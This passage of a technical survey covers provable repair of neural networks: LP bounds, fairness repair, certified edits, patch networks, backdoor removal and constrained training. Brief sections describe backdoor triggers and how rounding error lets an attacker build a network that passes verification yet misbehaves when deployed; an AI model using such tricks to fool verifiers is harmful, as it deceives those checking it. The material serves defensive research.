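Tao and colleagues tested how many dimensions a region could have if its repair had to finish within 20,000 seconds. They first allowed only some pixels to vary, each by up to 0.1. With 16 pixels, and so 65,536 corners, a repair took 13,193 seconds. They also let all the pixels vary, but in blocks whose pixels had to change by the same amount. With 14 blocks, a repair took 18,552 seconds. Each further dimension doubles the number of corners. Drawdown stayed under one point throughout, so the obstacle was describing the region rather than damage to the network.

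### Bounding the worst case

Two inequalities per pixel describe the same box without listing its corners. To use them, we can look for the worst violation at any point in the box instead of checking every corner. This keeps the problem convex when we repair the last layer.

Suppose that for every image in the pixel box, the frozen layers produce a feature vector v inside a box with centre c and radius rₖ in the direction of feature k. The smallest lead of the correct label l over another label j is

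min over v of (ŵ_l − ŵ_j) · v + b̂_l − b̂_j

For each fixed v, this lead is a linear function of the weights and biases. The minimum of many linear functions is concave, so its graph never falls below the straight line joining two of its points, and the weights for which a concave function is at least m form a convex set. The minimum also has a simple formula, because the worst v moves every feature to whichever end of its range hurts label l:

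(ŵ_l − ŵ_j) · c + b̂_l − b̂_j − Σₖ rₖ |ŵ_lk − ŵ_jk| ≥ m

The standard reformulation of absolute values turns this condition into linear constraints by adding one variable for each pair of feature and rival label. For a digit classifier with 150 features and nine rival labels, this adds 1,350 variables per region, far fewer than the 2¹⁵⁰ corners of the feature box.

In the two-feature example, the input (1, 2) had to change from label B to label A with a margin of 0.1. A's weights were (1, 0) and B's were (0, 1). If each feature can vary by up to 0.5, the worst point for A is (0.5, 2.5), where A's lead is −2 instead of −1. Raising A's second weight by t raises its lead there by 2.5t, so the smallest repair that reaches the margin is 2.1 / 2.5 = 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the single point. With a change of only 0.55, A would score 1.875 at (0.5, 2.5), still below B's 2.5.

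In the same example, the input with features (1, 1.5), which belongs to B, lies on the edge of the new box, so no repair of the last layer can now keep it in B. If the specification covers that point, the specification is contradictory. But a feature box normally contains many points that no permitted input can produce. If (1, 1.5) is relevant only because the box is too large, the bounds have made a possible repair look impossible.

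### What loose bounds cost

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to obtain a feature box. It computes a lowest and highest value for every unit from those of the layer before, as if all the units could reach their extremes at once. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the resulting error with a network that has two inputs, x₁ from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Its hidden units are

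h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

and its output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. Each hidden unit can reach 14, so interval arithmetic puts the lowest output at −1.8. But h₁ reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1. Their sum never exceeds 16, and the true minimum is −0.6.

Suppose the output must be non-negative for every permitted input. The table shows how much the last layer must change, measured as the sum of absolute changes, depending on how closely the bounds follow the real features.

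| Description of the features | Lowest output before repair | Smallest total change |
|---|---|---|
| Box, 0 to 14 for each unit | −1.8 | 0.129 |
| Linear bounds in x₁ and x₂ | −0.96 | 0.098 |
| Exact set of features | −0.6 | 0.075 |

The box makes the repair over 70% larger than necessary. The linear bounds lie in between. They limit h₁ to 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ to 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2, and so account for both units depending on the same inputs.

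With linear bounds, the possible features form a general polytope, for which the formula with absolute values no longer works. Finding the worst point p, a list of features and inputs together, is now an LP in its own right, and the unknown weights appear in its objective C. *Provable Fairness Repair* solves this with LP duality, which turns the minimum into a maximum over new variables λ:

min { C · p : Ap ≤ D } = max { −λ · D : Aᵀλ = −C, λ ≥ 0 }

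A and D are constants that contain the bounds. The right-hand side no longer multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown features. Any permitted λ gives a valid lower bound on the worst case, so the solver can choose λ and the new weights together using only linear constraints.

All of this assumes that the layers before the repaired one are frozen. Parametric linear relaxation removes this restriction by writing the bounds as functions of the unknown weights. If a unit's inputs lie in a known box, its largest possible pre-activation is a convex function of its weights. An upper bound u on its output only has to be at least zero and at least that value, which linear constraints can express. For a lower bound ℓ, we must choose in advance between zero and the smallest possible pre-activation. Later layers with fixed weights then add and subtract these bounds, so the problem remains an LP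 through to the output. Unlike APRNN, this approach lets units switch on and off within the region.

But crude bounds can again make the LP miss a repair that exists. In the example on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, let w be the new weight of the second hidden unit, whose output then lies between 0.5w and 1.5w, and let the third unit's output lie between ℓ and u. Proving that the network's output never exceeds −0.4 requires 0.5w − u ≥ 0.4, and proving that it never falls below −0.8 requires 1.5w − ℓ ≤ 0.8. Three times the first condition gives 1.5w ≥ 1.2 + 3u, which contradicts the second because ℓ cannot exceed u. The LP therefore has no solution, even though w = 0.8 is a valid repair. The bounds combine the second unit's output at x = 0.5 with the third unit's output at x = 1.5, which no single input produces. If h is the third unit's output, the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 1 and h ≤ 0.5(x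 − 0.5) relate h to x and are tight enough to prove the repair.

### Provable fairness repair

ProF, the tool that accompanies *Provable Fairness Repair*, applies worst-case constraints to networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. The specification requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender, race or age. Some versions also let the two people differ slightly in another attribute, such as by one working hour per week.

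ProF first trains the earlier layers to make the feature boxes smaller, then freezes them and repairs the last layer. The specification requires only that each person's decision be constant, so the solver uses a 0-1 variable for each person in the repair set to choose between "always yes" and "always no". This makes the problem a mixed-integer programme instead of an LP, and the worst-case time is exponential in the number of people, which does not grow with the size of the network. With 100 people, the average repair took 18 seconds, including the training.

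Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the original networks treated an average of 9.2% of the people in the repair set unfairly. ProF provably reduced this share to zero, while the best of three methods without guarantees left 2.8%. On the full datasets, ProF reduced the share from 10.6% to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. A version of ProF that used simple boxes instead of linear bounds also gave a guarantee, but it needed larger weight changes and lost more accuracy, as the small example suggests.

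The proof covers the 100 people and everyone who counts as similar to them. Outside that set, four tools searching for unfair decisions still found some in the repaired networks, on average between 5% and 16% as many as before. The networks were small tabular-data classifiers from earlier work on verifying fairness, and *Provable Fairness Repair* describes them only as having various numbers of layers and neurons. The paper argues that the method could scale further because it requires only a linear last layer. This argument holds for the solver, but the bounds tend to loosen as they pass through more layers.

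### Certified edits

The same kinds of bounds can check a change already made to a network. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, study edits that switch off chosen parts of a network to remove one skill (A) and preserve another (B). The network has a score for each skill, and a positive score means the skill is active. After the edit, the score for A must be at most zero throughout one region of inputs, and the score for B must remain positive throughout others. A verifier checks these conditions, and the certified radius is how far the regions can grow before the proof fails.

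They also prove that no fixed procedure that only queries the network at finitely many inputs can establish that the skill has gone. Given any list of tests, choose a value c of one input coordinate x and a width w so that no test falls between c − w and c + w. Three hidden units can then add the bump

β · [ ReLU(x − c + w) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w) ]

to the score for skill A. It rises to βw at c and is zero at every test. With the bias lowered by βw/2, the score is negative at every test but positive near c. An edited network that they built in this way passed 40,401 tests on a grid, and the verifier still found an input on which the skill survived. Such cases can also arise without anyone designing them. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, three passed every test in the same misleading way, with surviving regions that made up less than 1.5 millionths of the input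 space.

Uddin and colleagues could prove edits only for networks of modest size. The transformers in the table below have the general architecture of language models, and the proofs allow noise in the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols.

| Network | Kind of proof | Dimensions of noise | Certified radius for removal | Certified radius for preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden units | Exact | 2 | at least 0.6 | about 0.1 |
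| Transformer with threshold gates, 8 wide, 2 heads | Exact | 48 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Standard transformer, 2 layers, 64 wide, 4 heads | Bounds | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

Exact proofs became too slow even for small models. A one-head version of the threshold-gate transformer took 230 seconds at width 8 and exceeded the 300-second limit at width 12. Bounds handled about nine times as many dimensions, but left a gap between the certified radius and the smallest radius at which an attack broke the removal. For the standard transformer, the attack first succeeded at a radius of 0.03, over three times the certified one. Replacing one input symbol with another in that model moves its representation at least 324 times as far as the certified radius for removal, so the proof covers noise around given inputs but not changes of wording.

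Uddin and colleagues also had to choose skills with an exact definition, such as recognising whether one symbol occurs more often than another. Without one, there is no Y to prove anything about, and many harmful abilities of real language models have no such definition.

### Rounding error

Rounding makes a deployed network's output depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100 million. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two machines that add up the same layer in different orders can therefore produce different outputs, and an attacker can use this to build a network that passes verification but misbehaves when deployed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) showed that neglecting rounding error makes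 verification unsound, and that attackers can exploit this systematically in practice.

A safety margin solves the problem if it exceeds the largest possible rounding error. For their small networks in 64-bit arithmetic, Uddin and colleagues put that error at about 10⁻¹³. They re-proved their main results for the smallest network with a margin of 10⁻⁹, and used 10⁻⁶ for the threshold-gate transformer. They also built a case without a margin, in which the exact solver proved a claim that the running program violated by about 10⁻¹⁶. Larger networks and lower precision generally require larger margins, which make the repair larger or impossible.

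Rounding can also make a repair impossible, even when one exists in real numbers. In the repair on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the second unit's weight had to be exactly 0.8, which binary arithmetic cannot store. The nearest 32-bit value is about 0.80000001, which puts the output at input 1 just below −0.8. Any value under 0.8 puts the output at input 0.5 just above −0.4. Adding a margin does not help, because the LP then has no solution.

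## Side effects of a repair on other inputs

A specification constrains the repaired network only on the inputs it covers. To protect the other inputs, most of the convex methods keep the change to the weights small, but a small change can still cause errors. In the two-feature example, even the smallest possible repair made the network misclassify an input that it had classified correctly.

### Small weight changes, small output changes and local changes

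Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 10 and computes wx + b. Both w and b are 0, so it always outputs 0, but the output at x = 2 has to be at least 1. The table compares three repairs.

| Repair | Total change in w and b | Largest change in output | Inputs with a new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set w to 0.5 | 0.5 | 5, at x = 10 | All except 0 |
| Set b to 1 | 1 | 1, everywhere | All |
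| Add ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3) | 0, but three new hidden units | 1, at x = 2 | Only those between 1 and 3 |

Changing w needs the smallest weight change but has by far the largest effect on the outputs. Changing b affects every input, but its largest output change is only 1, the minimum possible because every repair has to raise the output at 2 by at least 1. The added units form a bump with the same largest output change, and they don't affect inputs outside the interval from 1 to 3. Like a small weight change, a local repair doesn't guarantee a small output change, because a bump could be narrow and very tall.

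None of these repairs is best in every case. If the output at x = 5 was also too low, changing w or b would correct it, but the bump would not.

### Natural adversarial examples

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested how well small weight changes protect other inputs in SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. They reduced its outputs to nine ImageNet classes, on which it classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images correctly. The repair set came from a collection of 752 natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that networks commonly misclassify. SqueezeNet classified only 18.6% of the collection correctly, and it labelled one photograph of a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence.

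The experiment compared repair using the LP for decoupled networks with fine-tuning that changed all the parameters until the network classified every repair image correctly. One version of fine-tuning used 2 images per gradient step, and the other used 16. The table gives the drawdown in percentage points and the running time.

| Repair images | LP, best layer | Fine-tuning, 2 per step | Fine-tuning, 16 per step |
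|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 (1 min 39 s) | 10.2 (4 min 32 s) | 8.2 (9 min 24 s) |
| 200 | 1.1 (2 min 51 s) | 9.6 (12 min 20 s) | 9.6 (26 min 35 s) |
| 400 | 5.1 (4 min 45 s) | 13.8 (34 min 3 s) | 11.1 (1 h 9 min) |
| 752 | 5.3 (8 min 28 s) | 15.4 (1 h 22 min) | 13.4 (2 h 33 min) |

With all 752 images, fine-tuning caused more than twice as much drawdown as the LP. The drawdown set contained only about 500 images, so one image accounts for 0.2 points and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

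Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried the fine-tuning method from the foggy-digit experiment, which changes one layer and stops early. It improved accuracy on ordinary images by 0.4 points but repaired almost nothing. Afterwards, the network classified only 18.2% or 19.4% of the 752 repair images correctly, depending on the number of images per step.

The table overstates the LP's performance in two ways. Its drawdown is for the best layer, which Sotoudeh and Thakur picked using the same 500 images. Its running time covers only that layer, but a user would have to try all the layers to find the best one. For 752 images, this took 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel or 4 hours 10 minutes in sequence, which is no faster than fine-tuning.

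The choice of layer mattered more than the choice between the LP and fine-tuning. With 752 images, drawdown ranged from 5.3 points for the best layer to 58.8 for the worst, although each repair was the smallest possible for its layer. The worst layer was also the quickest to repair. Changes to early layers generally did more damage, perhaps because every later layer depends on their features. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest repairing later layers in ImageNet networks. In their foggy-digit experiments, however, repairing the middle layer caused less drawdown than repairing the last.

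With up to 400 images, the LP could repair any of the ten layers tested. The full set of 752 images requires 6,016 inequalities, eight per image, and two layers had no repair that satisfied them all. Fine-tuning could still correct every image because it could change all the layers together.

The experiment does not measure generalisation, because these photographs share no flaw that a repair could also correct in other images. Tao and colleagues likewise reported only drawdown when they corrected 50 natural adversarial examples in each of two much larger classifiers. The drawdown on 50,000 validation images was 1.33 points for one classifier and 0.72 for the other.

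### Patching a linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduced REASSURE, which repairs real networks with something like the bump in the first example. It keeps all the original weights and adds the output of a small patch network, which is active only in the linear region that contains the failure and in a thin strip around it.

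Their example network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The output must lie between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The only faulty linear region is A, where both units are on and the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3.

REASSURE first uses an LP to find a linear correction p that makes f + p satisfy the specification throughout A, with the largest value of |p| on A as small as possible. One solution is to subtract a third of the output:

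p(x) = −x₁ − x₂/3 + 1/3

The corrected output then ranges from 0 to 2. The largest change is 1, at the corner (1, 1), and no repair can make it smaller because the output there has to fall from 3 to 2. The correction printed in the paper, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, does not work because it makes the output −0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4). For regions with many dimensions, LP duality avoids listing the corners, as it does in the fairness repairs.

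Adding p everywhere would change other regions too, so REASSURE builds a support network g that equals 1 on A and drops to 0 just outside. Each inequality that defines A has the form s ≥ 0, where s is a linear function of the input. For each one, the support network computes

ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

which is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if s is −1/γ or less. Adding these values for all k inequalities, subtracting k − 1 and applying a ReLU gives g. The complete patch is

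h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

where K is at least as large as |p| can be for any input. On A, g is 1 and h equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the original network is unchanged.

In the example, with γ = 10 and K = 1, the output at the corner (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1.33. At (0.95, 0), just outside A, it falls only from 1.9 to 1.78, and at (0.9, 0) it stays at 1.8. The output therefore has no jumps, unlike a decoupled network's.

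Fu and Li prove that if γ is large enough, the patch has no effect on any linear region that doesn't touch A, and that every neighbouring region that met the specification still meets it. They also prove that no other repair that is linear on A has a smaller maximum output change. They don't say how large γ has to be, leaving that to future work.

REASSURE's claim of soundness has exceptions. Tao and colleagues point out that if several inputs in one linear region need incompatible corrections, it returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. If two neighbouring faulty regions have different specifications, the output on their shared boundary may violate both.

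In Fu and Li's experiments, REASSURE had much smaller side effects than the decoupled method or fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Fu and Li compared only the two provable methods on the collision-avoidance network, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs.

| Repair set | Before | REASSURE | Decoupled network | Fine-tuning | Retraining with original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
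| 100 misread digits | 98.0 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 81.9 | 99.0 |
| 87 faulty collision-avoidance regions | 97.9 | 97.8 | 85.6 | – | – |
| 50 natural adversarial examples | 83.1 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 82.1 (96% repaired) |

The misread digits came from the same 10,000 test images that Fu and Li used to measure accuracy, so correcting 100 of them raises accuracy by one percentage point by itself. REASSURE raised accuracy by exactly one point, which suggests that it changed almost no other answers. The decoupled network ended up at 96.1%, so it must have lost about 2.9 points on the other images. REASSURE also removed all 100 watermarks from the digit classifier used in the last-layer experiments and kept its accuracy at 96.8%, whereas the last-layer repair had reduced it to about 5%.

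For the collision-avoidance network, Fu and Li also checked 79 linear regions that satisfied the mirror image of the repaired property. REASSURE made none of them incorrect. The decoupled method made as many as 8% of them incorrect when it repaired the first hidden layer, and as many as 66% when it repaired the last.

For the natural adversarial examples, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer of the classifier, where it needed about 500,000 parameters, because a patch that took the pixels of a large photograph as input would have needed hundreds of millions. The guarantee of locality therefore applies only to that layer's features. Two very different photographs can have similar features, which may explain why accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

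Each patch also makes the network larger. In the collision-avoidance network, which has about 3,000 parameters, a patch added only 66 on average once Fu and Li had removed redundant inequalities. Patches for image classifiers are far larger. Tao and colleagues calculated that each patch adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has only 89,610. Repairing 500 points in another digit classifier with REASSURE increased its size from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and classifying one image then took a minute and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

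### The lookup-table argument

Tao and colleagues' experiment with three classifiers and 100 foggy digits included a lookup table like the one in the introduction. The table and REASSURE both got every repair image correct, with no drawdown and no generalisation. Creating the table took less than a second, while REASSURE took between eight minutes and more than four hours. APRNN had some drawdown, but it also corrected many foggy digits outside the repair set.

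REASSURE corrects a whole linear region instead of a single point, so in principle it does more than a lookup table. But with 784 pixels and hundreds of hidden units, such a region is tiny, and another foggy digit is very unlikely to fall inside it. In a network with three inputs, a linear region can cover a meaningful range of situations, which makes a local patch much more useful.

A lookup table can also provably satisfy a specification that covers infinitely many inputs. For the rotated foggy eights, Tao and colleagues built one that uses an LP solver to check whether each new image lies in a repaired polytope, and outputs "8" if it does. This satisfies the specification on every polytope, again with no drawdown and no generalisation.

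Efficacy and drawdown are therefore not enough to judge a repair when the failures have a common cause, such as fog. To generalise, a repair has to change the network's outputs on inputs outside the specification, and some of those outputs may have been correct. A strictly local repair avoids that risk but leaves similar failures in place. If the failures are unrelated, as with the natural adversarial examples, generalisation offers little benefit and a local repair makes more sense.

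The trade-off is not strict, though, since APRNN did better than the decoupled method on both measures. Fu and Li suggest that attaching a patch to a later layer could also help a repair generalise to images with similar features, but they did not test this.

Ordinary drawdown sets can also miss damage to inputs close to the repaired ones, because they contain unrelated inputs. *PatchBench* (2026) scores methods that steer a model's internal activations on how well they correct harmful neighbours of a failure and preserve benign ones. AST corrected many harmful neighbours but often caused major regressions on benign ones. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer generally preserved benign neighbours much better, and in several cases corrected harmful ones about as well.

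### Searching for repairs that preserve accuracy

Accuracy is a count of correct answers, so it changes in jumps as the weights vary. Neither gradient descent nor an LP can optimise it directly, which is one reason to minimise weight distance instead. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with SHARPEN, a search method that only has to evaluate each candidate repair.

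SHARPEN first selects a small number of units to change. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that here divides an output score among the network's units according to their average contributions. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them in one backward pass. To remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the network output an attacker's chosen label), it compares each unit's contribution in the faulty network with its contribution in a clean version. This limits the method's practical value, because someone who still has the clean network could use that network instead.

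SHARPEN then generates random changes to the selected units' weights, evaluates them, and shifts the search towards the best ones. The objective combines the remaining violation, the loss of accuracy on clean data, the difference in activations and the size of the weight change. In the backdoor experiments, the loss of accuracy had a coefficient of 20 and the squared weight change had a coefficient of 0.001. SHARPEN does not guarantee that the repaired network meets a specification.

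Sun and colleagues tested a repair for backdoors on three networks, with three types of backdoor each, and reported the results as relative changes. The attacks' success rate fell by 87% to nearly 100%. Accuracy fell by 0.6% to 2.6% in five of the nine cases and by 11.3% in one. It rose in the other three, perhaps because training on the backdoor images had reduced it before the repair.

Both the repair and its side effects depended on which units were changed. For one backdoor, changing the units with the highest scores reduced the attack's success rate by 99.1% and accuracy by 0.6%. Changing random units reduced the success rate by only 0.5% and accuracy by 1.5%.

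SHARPEN also had much smaller side effects than APRNN on one of two networks that both methods repaired on adversarial examples. It reduced that network's accuracy by 0.4%, compared with 34.0% for APRNN. On the other network the losses were similar, at 0.7% for SHARPEN and 0.6% for APRNN. When SHARPEN repaired unfair decisions, accuracy fell by 1.8% on average. A different search algorithm removed more of the unfairness (87% instead of 78%) but increased the loss to 3.0%.

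Sun and colleagues rank methods by a single score, the percentage reduction in the violation minus the percentage loss of accuracy. In the case where SHARPEN reduced accuracy by 11.3%, it scored 88.5. On the same task, APRNN reduced accuracy by only 0.1% but removed less of the backdoor, so it scored 88.1. Despite the similar scores, a user who mainly cares about ordinary inputs would prefer APRNN's repair.

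## Combining retraining with convex optimisation

Corrections made by gradient training tend to generalise to similar inputs. In the largest foggy-digit experiment, for example, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings corrected more new images than the LP. A convex solver enforces a correction exactly, but its objective usually minimises only the size of the change. Several methods therefore train first, to move the weights to values that suit many similar inputs, and then use the solver to correct the remaining failures.

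### Why the order matters

The solver's constraints hold in the finished network if the solver runs last. Any gradient step taken afterwards can break them, so the network needs another check after further training. The risk is high because an LP solution usually lies on the edge of the permitted set, where even a small step can violate a constraint.

In the two-feature example, the smallest ℓ₁ repair made A win on (1, 2) by the required 0.1, but it also flipped (1, 1.5) to A, when its correct label is B. One training step on (1, 1.5) corrects this if we update the two labels' weights using cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and a learning rate of 0.1. A's lead on that input falls from 0.325 to −0.052. But the same step undoes the repair by lowering A's lead on (1, 2) from 0.1 to −0.364.

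Projected gradient descent prevents this by following each gradient step with a projection Π, which moves the weights to the nearest point in the permitted set:

θ ← Π( θ − η ∇L(θ) )

Here η is the learning rate. PGD attacks do the same with pixels instead of weights. In the example, the projection brings A's lead on (1, 2) back to 0.1 and leaves its lead on (1, 1.5) at 0.319, slightly lower than before the step. After about 60 such rounds, the network classifies both inputs correctly.

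Running the solver only once, after training, takes less computation. If training changes only the last layer, the feature vectors and the constraints of the standard last-layer LP stay the same, so training affects only the starting weights from which the LP measures changes. If training also changes earlier layers, the feature vectors change too, which may make a last-layer repair possible or impossible. In either case, the LP changes the trained weights as little as the constraints allow, so it also tends to preserve any damage that training has done to the network's behaviour on other inputs.

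### PRoViT

Nawas and colleagues use this order in PRoViT, a repair method for patch-based image classifiers, known as vision transformers. It works as follows:

1. Freeze every layer except the last and run one round of fine-tuning on the repair set.
2. Run the network on every repair image. If all the answers are right, stop.
3. Otherwise, solve an LP for new last-layer weights and biases, changing only those of the labels that occur in the repair set.

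Let K be the set of labels in the repair set. The reduced LP in step 3 is

minimise ‖Ŵ_K − W_K‖ + ‖b̂_K − b_K‖

subject to ŷ_l > ŷ_j for every other label j in K, and ŷ_l > max y

for every repair image with correct label l. Here ŷ contains the new scores for that image, and max y is the highest score that any label had before the LP.

These conditions are enough to give l the highest score. The first condition keeps every other label in K below l. Labels outside K keep their old scores, which are at most max y, so the second condition ensures that l exceeds them too. In the two-feature example, K contains only A, and the reduced LP raises A's second weight by 0.55, as one of the standard LP's solutions did.

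The second condition is stricter than necessary, because max y includes the old scores of labels in K, which the LP could lower. But the reduced LP still has a solution whenever the standard one does. We can construct one by taking the standard solution's weights and biases for the labels in K and adding the same large number to each of these biases. The labels in K keep their order, and if the number is large enough, their scores all exceed every old score. This would be a bad repair, because it would favour the labels in K on every image, but the objective steers the LP away from it.

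With p features and |S| repair images, the reduced LP has p|K| + |K| unknowns and |K||S| inequalities, so its size no longer depends on the total number of labels. The table compares the two LPs on ViT-B/16, the transformer that was too large for the standard LP. The counts of unknowns exclude the extra variables for the norm.

| Repair set | Standard LP: unknowns, inequalities | Time | Reduced LP: unknowns, inequalities | Time |
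|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images, 2 labels | 769,000, 99,900 | 1,580 s | 1,538, 200 | 17 s |
| 700 images, 14 labels | 769,000, 699,300 | 28,115 s | 10,766, 9,800 | 261 s |
| 2,000 images, 40 labels | 769,000, 1,998,000 | out of memory | 30,760, 80,000 | 1,423 s |

With 700 images, both LPs had a drawdown of less than 0.03 points and a generalisation of about 12, so changing fewer weights did not worsen the results. With 2,000 images, the reduced LP had a drawdown of 0.12 points and a generalisation of 11.7.

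### Results on vision transformers

Nawas and colleagues also compared the combined method with each of its parts and with fine-tuning of the whole network. For each label in the repair set, they took five photographs and added fog, frost, snow or brightness at five strengths. Rotating each result to five angles gave 500 repair images per label. Before repair, the networks classified only 16% to 24% of these images correctly. They measured generalisation on 45 other photographs per label, altered in the same way, and drawdown on the ordinary ImageNet validation images.

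The table gives the results, in percentage points, for DeiT, one of two transformers in the experiment. Both forms of fine-tuning had to continue until the model classified every repair image correctly.

| Method | Drawdown, 2,000 images | Generalisation | Time | Drawdown, 10,000 images | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 81.51 | 36.18 | 2,681 s | – | – | over 20,000 s |
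| Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.28 | 54.33 | 2,282 s | 4.33 | 35.75 | 3,050 s |
| Reduced LP | −0.01 | 44.76 | 386 s | 0.05 | 31.45 | 2,576 s |
| Fine-tuning, then LP | −0.01 | 50.01 | 535 s | 0.62 | 37.49 | 3,291 s |

With 2,000 images from four labels, the combination had as little drawdown as the LP, and its generalisation was about halfway between those of the LP and last-layer fine-tuning. With 10,000 images from 20 labels, it generalised best and had a seventh of the drawdown of last-layer fine-tuning. Results for the other transformer, ViT-L/32, were similar. Much of the drawdown from fine-tuning alone probably comes from having to continue until it fixes the images that are hardest to correct, which the combination leaves to the LP.

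The comparison with full fine-tuning is less informative. Fine-tuning reduced DeiT's accuracy on ordinary images from 81.7% to 0.2%. A network that chose only among the four repaired labels could reach at most 0.4%, so the fine-tuned network had probably almost stopped using the other 996. This would be expected if its new training data contained only four labels. A fairer baseline would have mixed in ordinary images with the other labels.

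The generalisation figures also need some caution, because every image in these sets belongs to a repaired label. A repair that made the network choose one of these labels for any bad-weather image would score well, and the drawdown set might not reveal the problem. Foggy images of the other labels would be a better test.

### Convolutional networks

Last-layer repair worked much less well on two older image classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19. The table gives their drawdown in percentage points after repairs with 2,000 images.

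| Network | Accuracy before | Reduced LP | Fine-tuning, last layer | Fine-tuning, then LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 11.28 | 77.92 | 77.87 |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 1.03 | 56.01 | 45.97 |

Generalisation was between 50 and 57 points in all six cases. Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair does not suit these networks. They suggest that convolutional networks condense the information in an image differently from transformers, and leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

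Their conclusion fits ResNet152 better than VGG19. On VGG19, the LP alone had a drawdown of only 1.03 points, and 1.86 with 10,000 images. The combination was far worse because fine-tuning caused a large drawdown, and most of it remained after the LP.

One possible reason is that the features of both convolutional networks come from ReLU units and are never negative. Raising a label's weights therefore raises its score or leaves it unchanged on every image. A transformer's features can be positive or negative, so the same change raises the score on some images and lowers it on others. The learning rate may also have been too high for these networks. Nawas and colleagues do not test either explanation.

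### Projection during training

An LP can also serve as the projection in a training loop. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) uses one to train networks that steer a wheeled robot to a goal without hitting obstacles.

Their method starts from a mathematical model of the robot's motion and divides the robot's possible positions and headings into cells. A ReLU network steers by a linear rule, kx + b, on each of its linear regions, and the method divides the possible values of k and b into boxes. For each cell and box, it computes an outer bound on where the robot could be one time step later. If the bound includes an obstacle, the method rules out that box for that cell. It then treats any cell with no boxes left as an obstacle and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

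Each remaining cell gets its own small network and one of its safe boxes. After each round of training, an LP changes the output layer so that k and b lie inside this box on every linear region that overlaps the cell. The hidden layers stay fixed during this step, so the linear regions do too, and k and b depend linearly on the unknown weights. For a single steering command, the LP minimises

max over corners x of Σⱼ |Δwⱼ| hⱼ(x) + |Δb|

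where hⱼ(x) is the output of hidden unit j, and the corners are those of the linear regions within the cell. This is an upper bound on how much the command can change anywhere in the cell. It therefore limits side effects more directly than the size of the weight change does.

Once every cell's network has been projected this way, the robot provably never hits an obstacle from any starting point in the safe cells, if the model of its motion is accurate. The proof does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, which depends on how well training went and needs a separate check. The projection also requires the LP to have a solution. If all the hidden units are off in part of a cell, for example, the command is constant there, so no output weights can satisfy a box that requires a nonzero slope.

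Sun and Shoukry tested the method in two simulated workspaces with 552 and 904 cells, using four hidden units per network. Collecting the data and training the networks took about 14 and 22 minutes. In the trips they plotted, many of which started close to obstacles, the robot avoided every obstacle and reached the goal. Ordinary imitation learning on the same data led to collisions from some starting points, even with three hidden layers of 128 units. However, these experiments used only one projection, at the end of training, so they test the same order as PRoViT and do not show whether repeated projection is better.

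The method also needs much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. In a test with simple linear motion, the number of cells rose from 69 in two dimensions to 17,664 in ten, where working out the transitions between cells took nearly three hours.

*Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) alternates gradient descent and output-layer projection in the same way. An earlier method, from *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control* (2018), replaces the projection with a softer step. After a gradient step to the weights w′, it chooses the weights w that minimise

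½‖w − w′‖² + ηλ g(w)

where g measures the violation and λ sets its importance. For a finite λ, the best w may still violate the constraint, so this step gives no guarantee.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) addresses training that continues from weights that already satisfy the constraints. Its method uses sampled values of the constraints to choose small steps that keep them satisfied. This could in principle allow further training after a repair without undoing it. But the method requires an estimate of how quickly each constraint can change as the weights move. In practice, it bases this estimate on the steepest change among its samples, so the constraints could still fail if a steeper change exists nearby.

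### Physical laws and slopes

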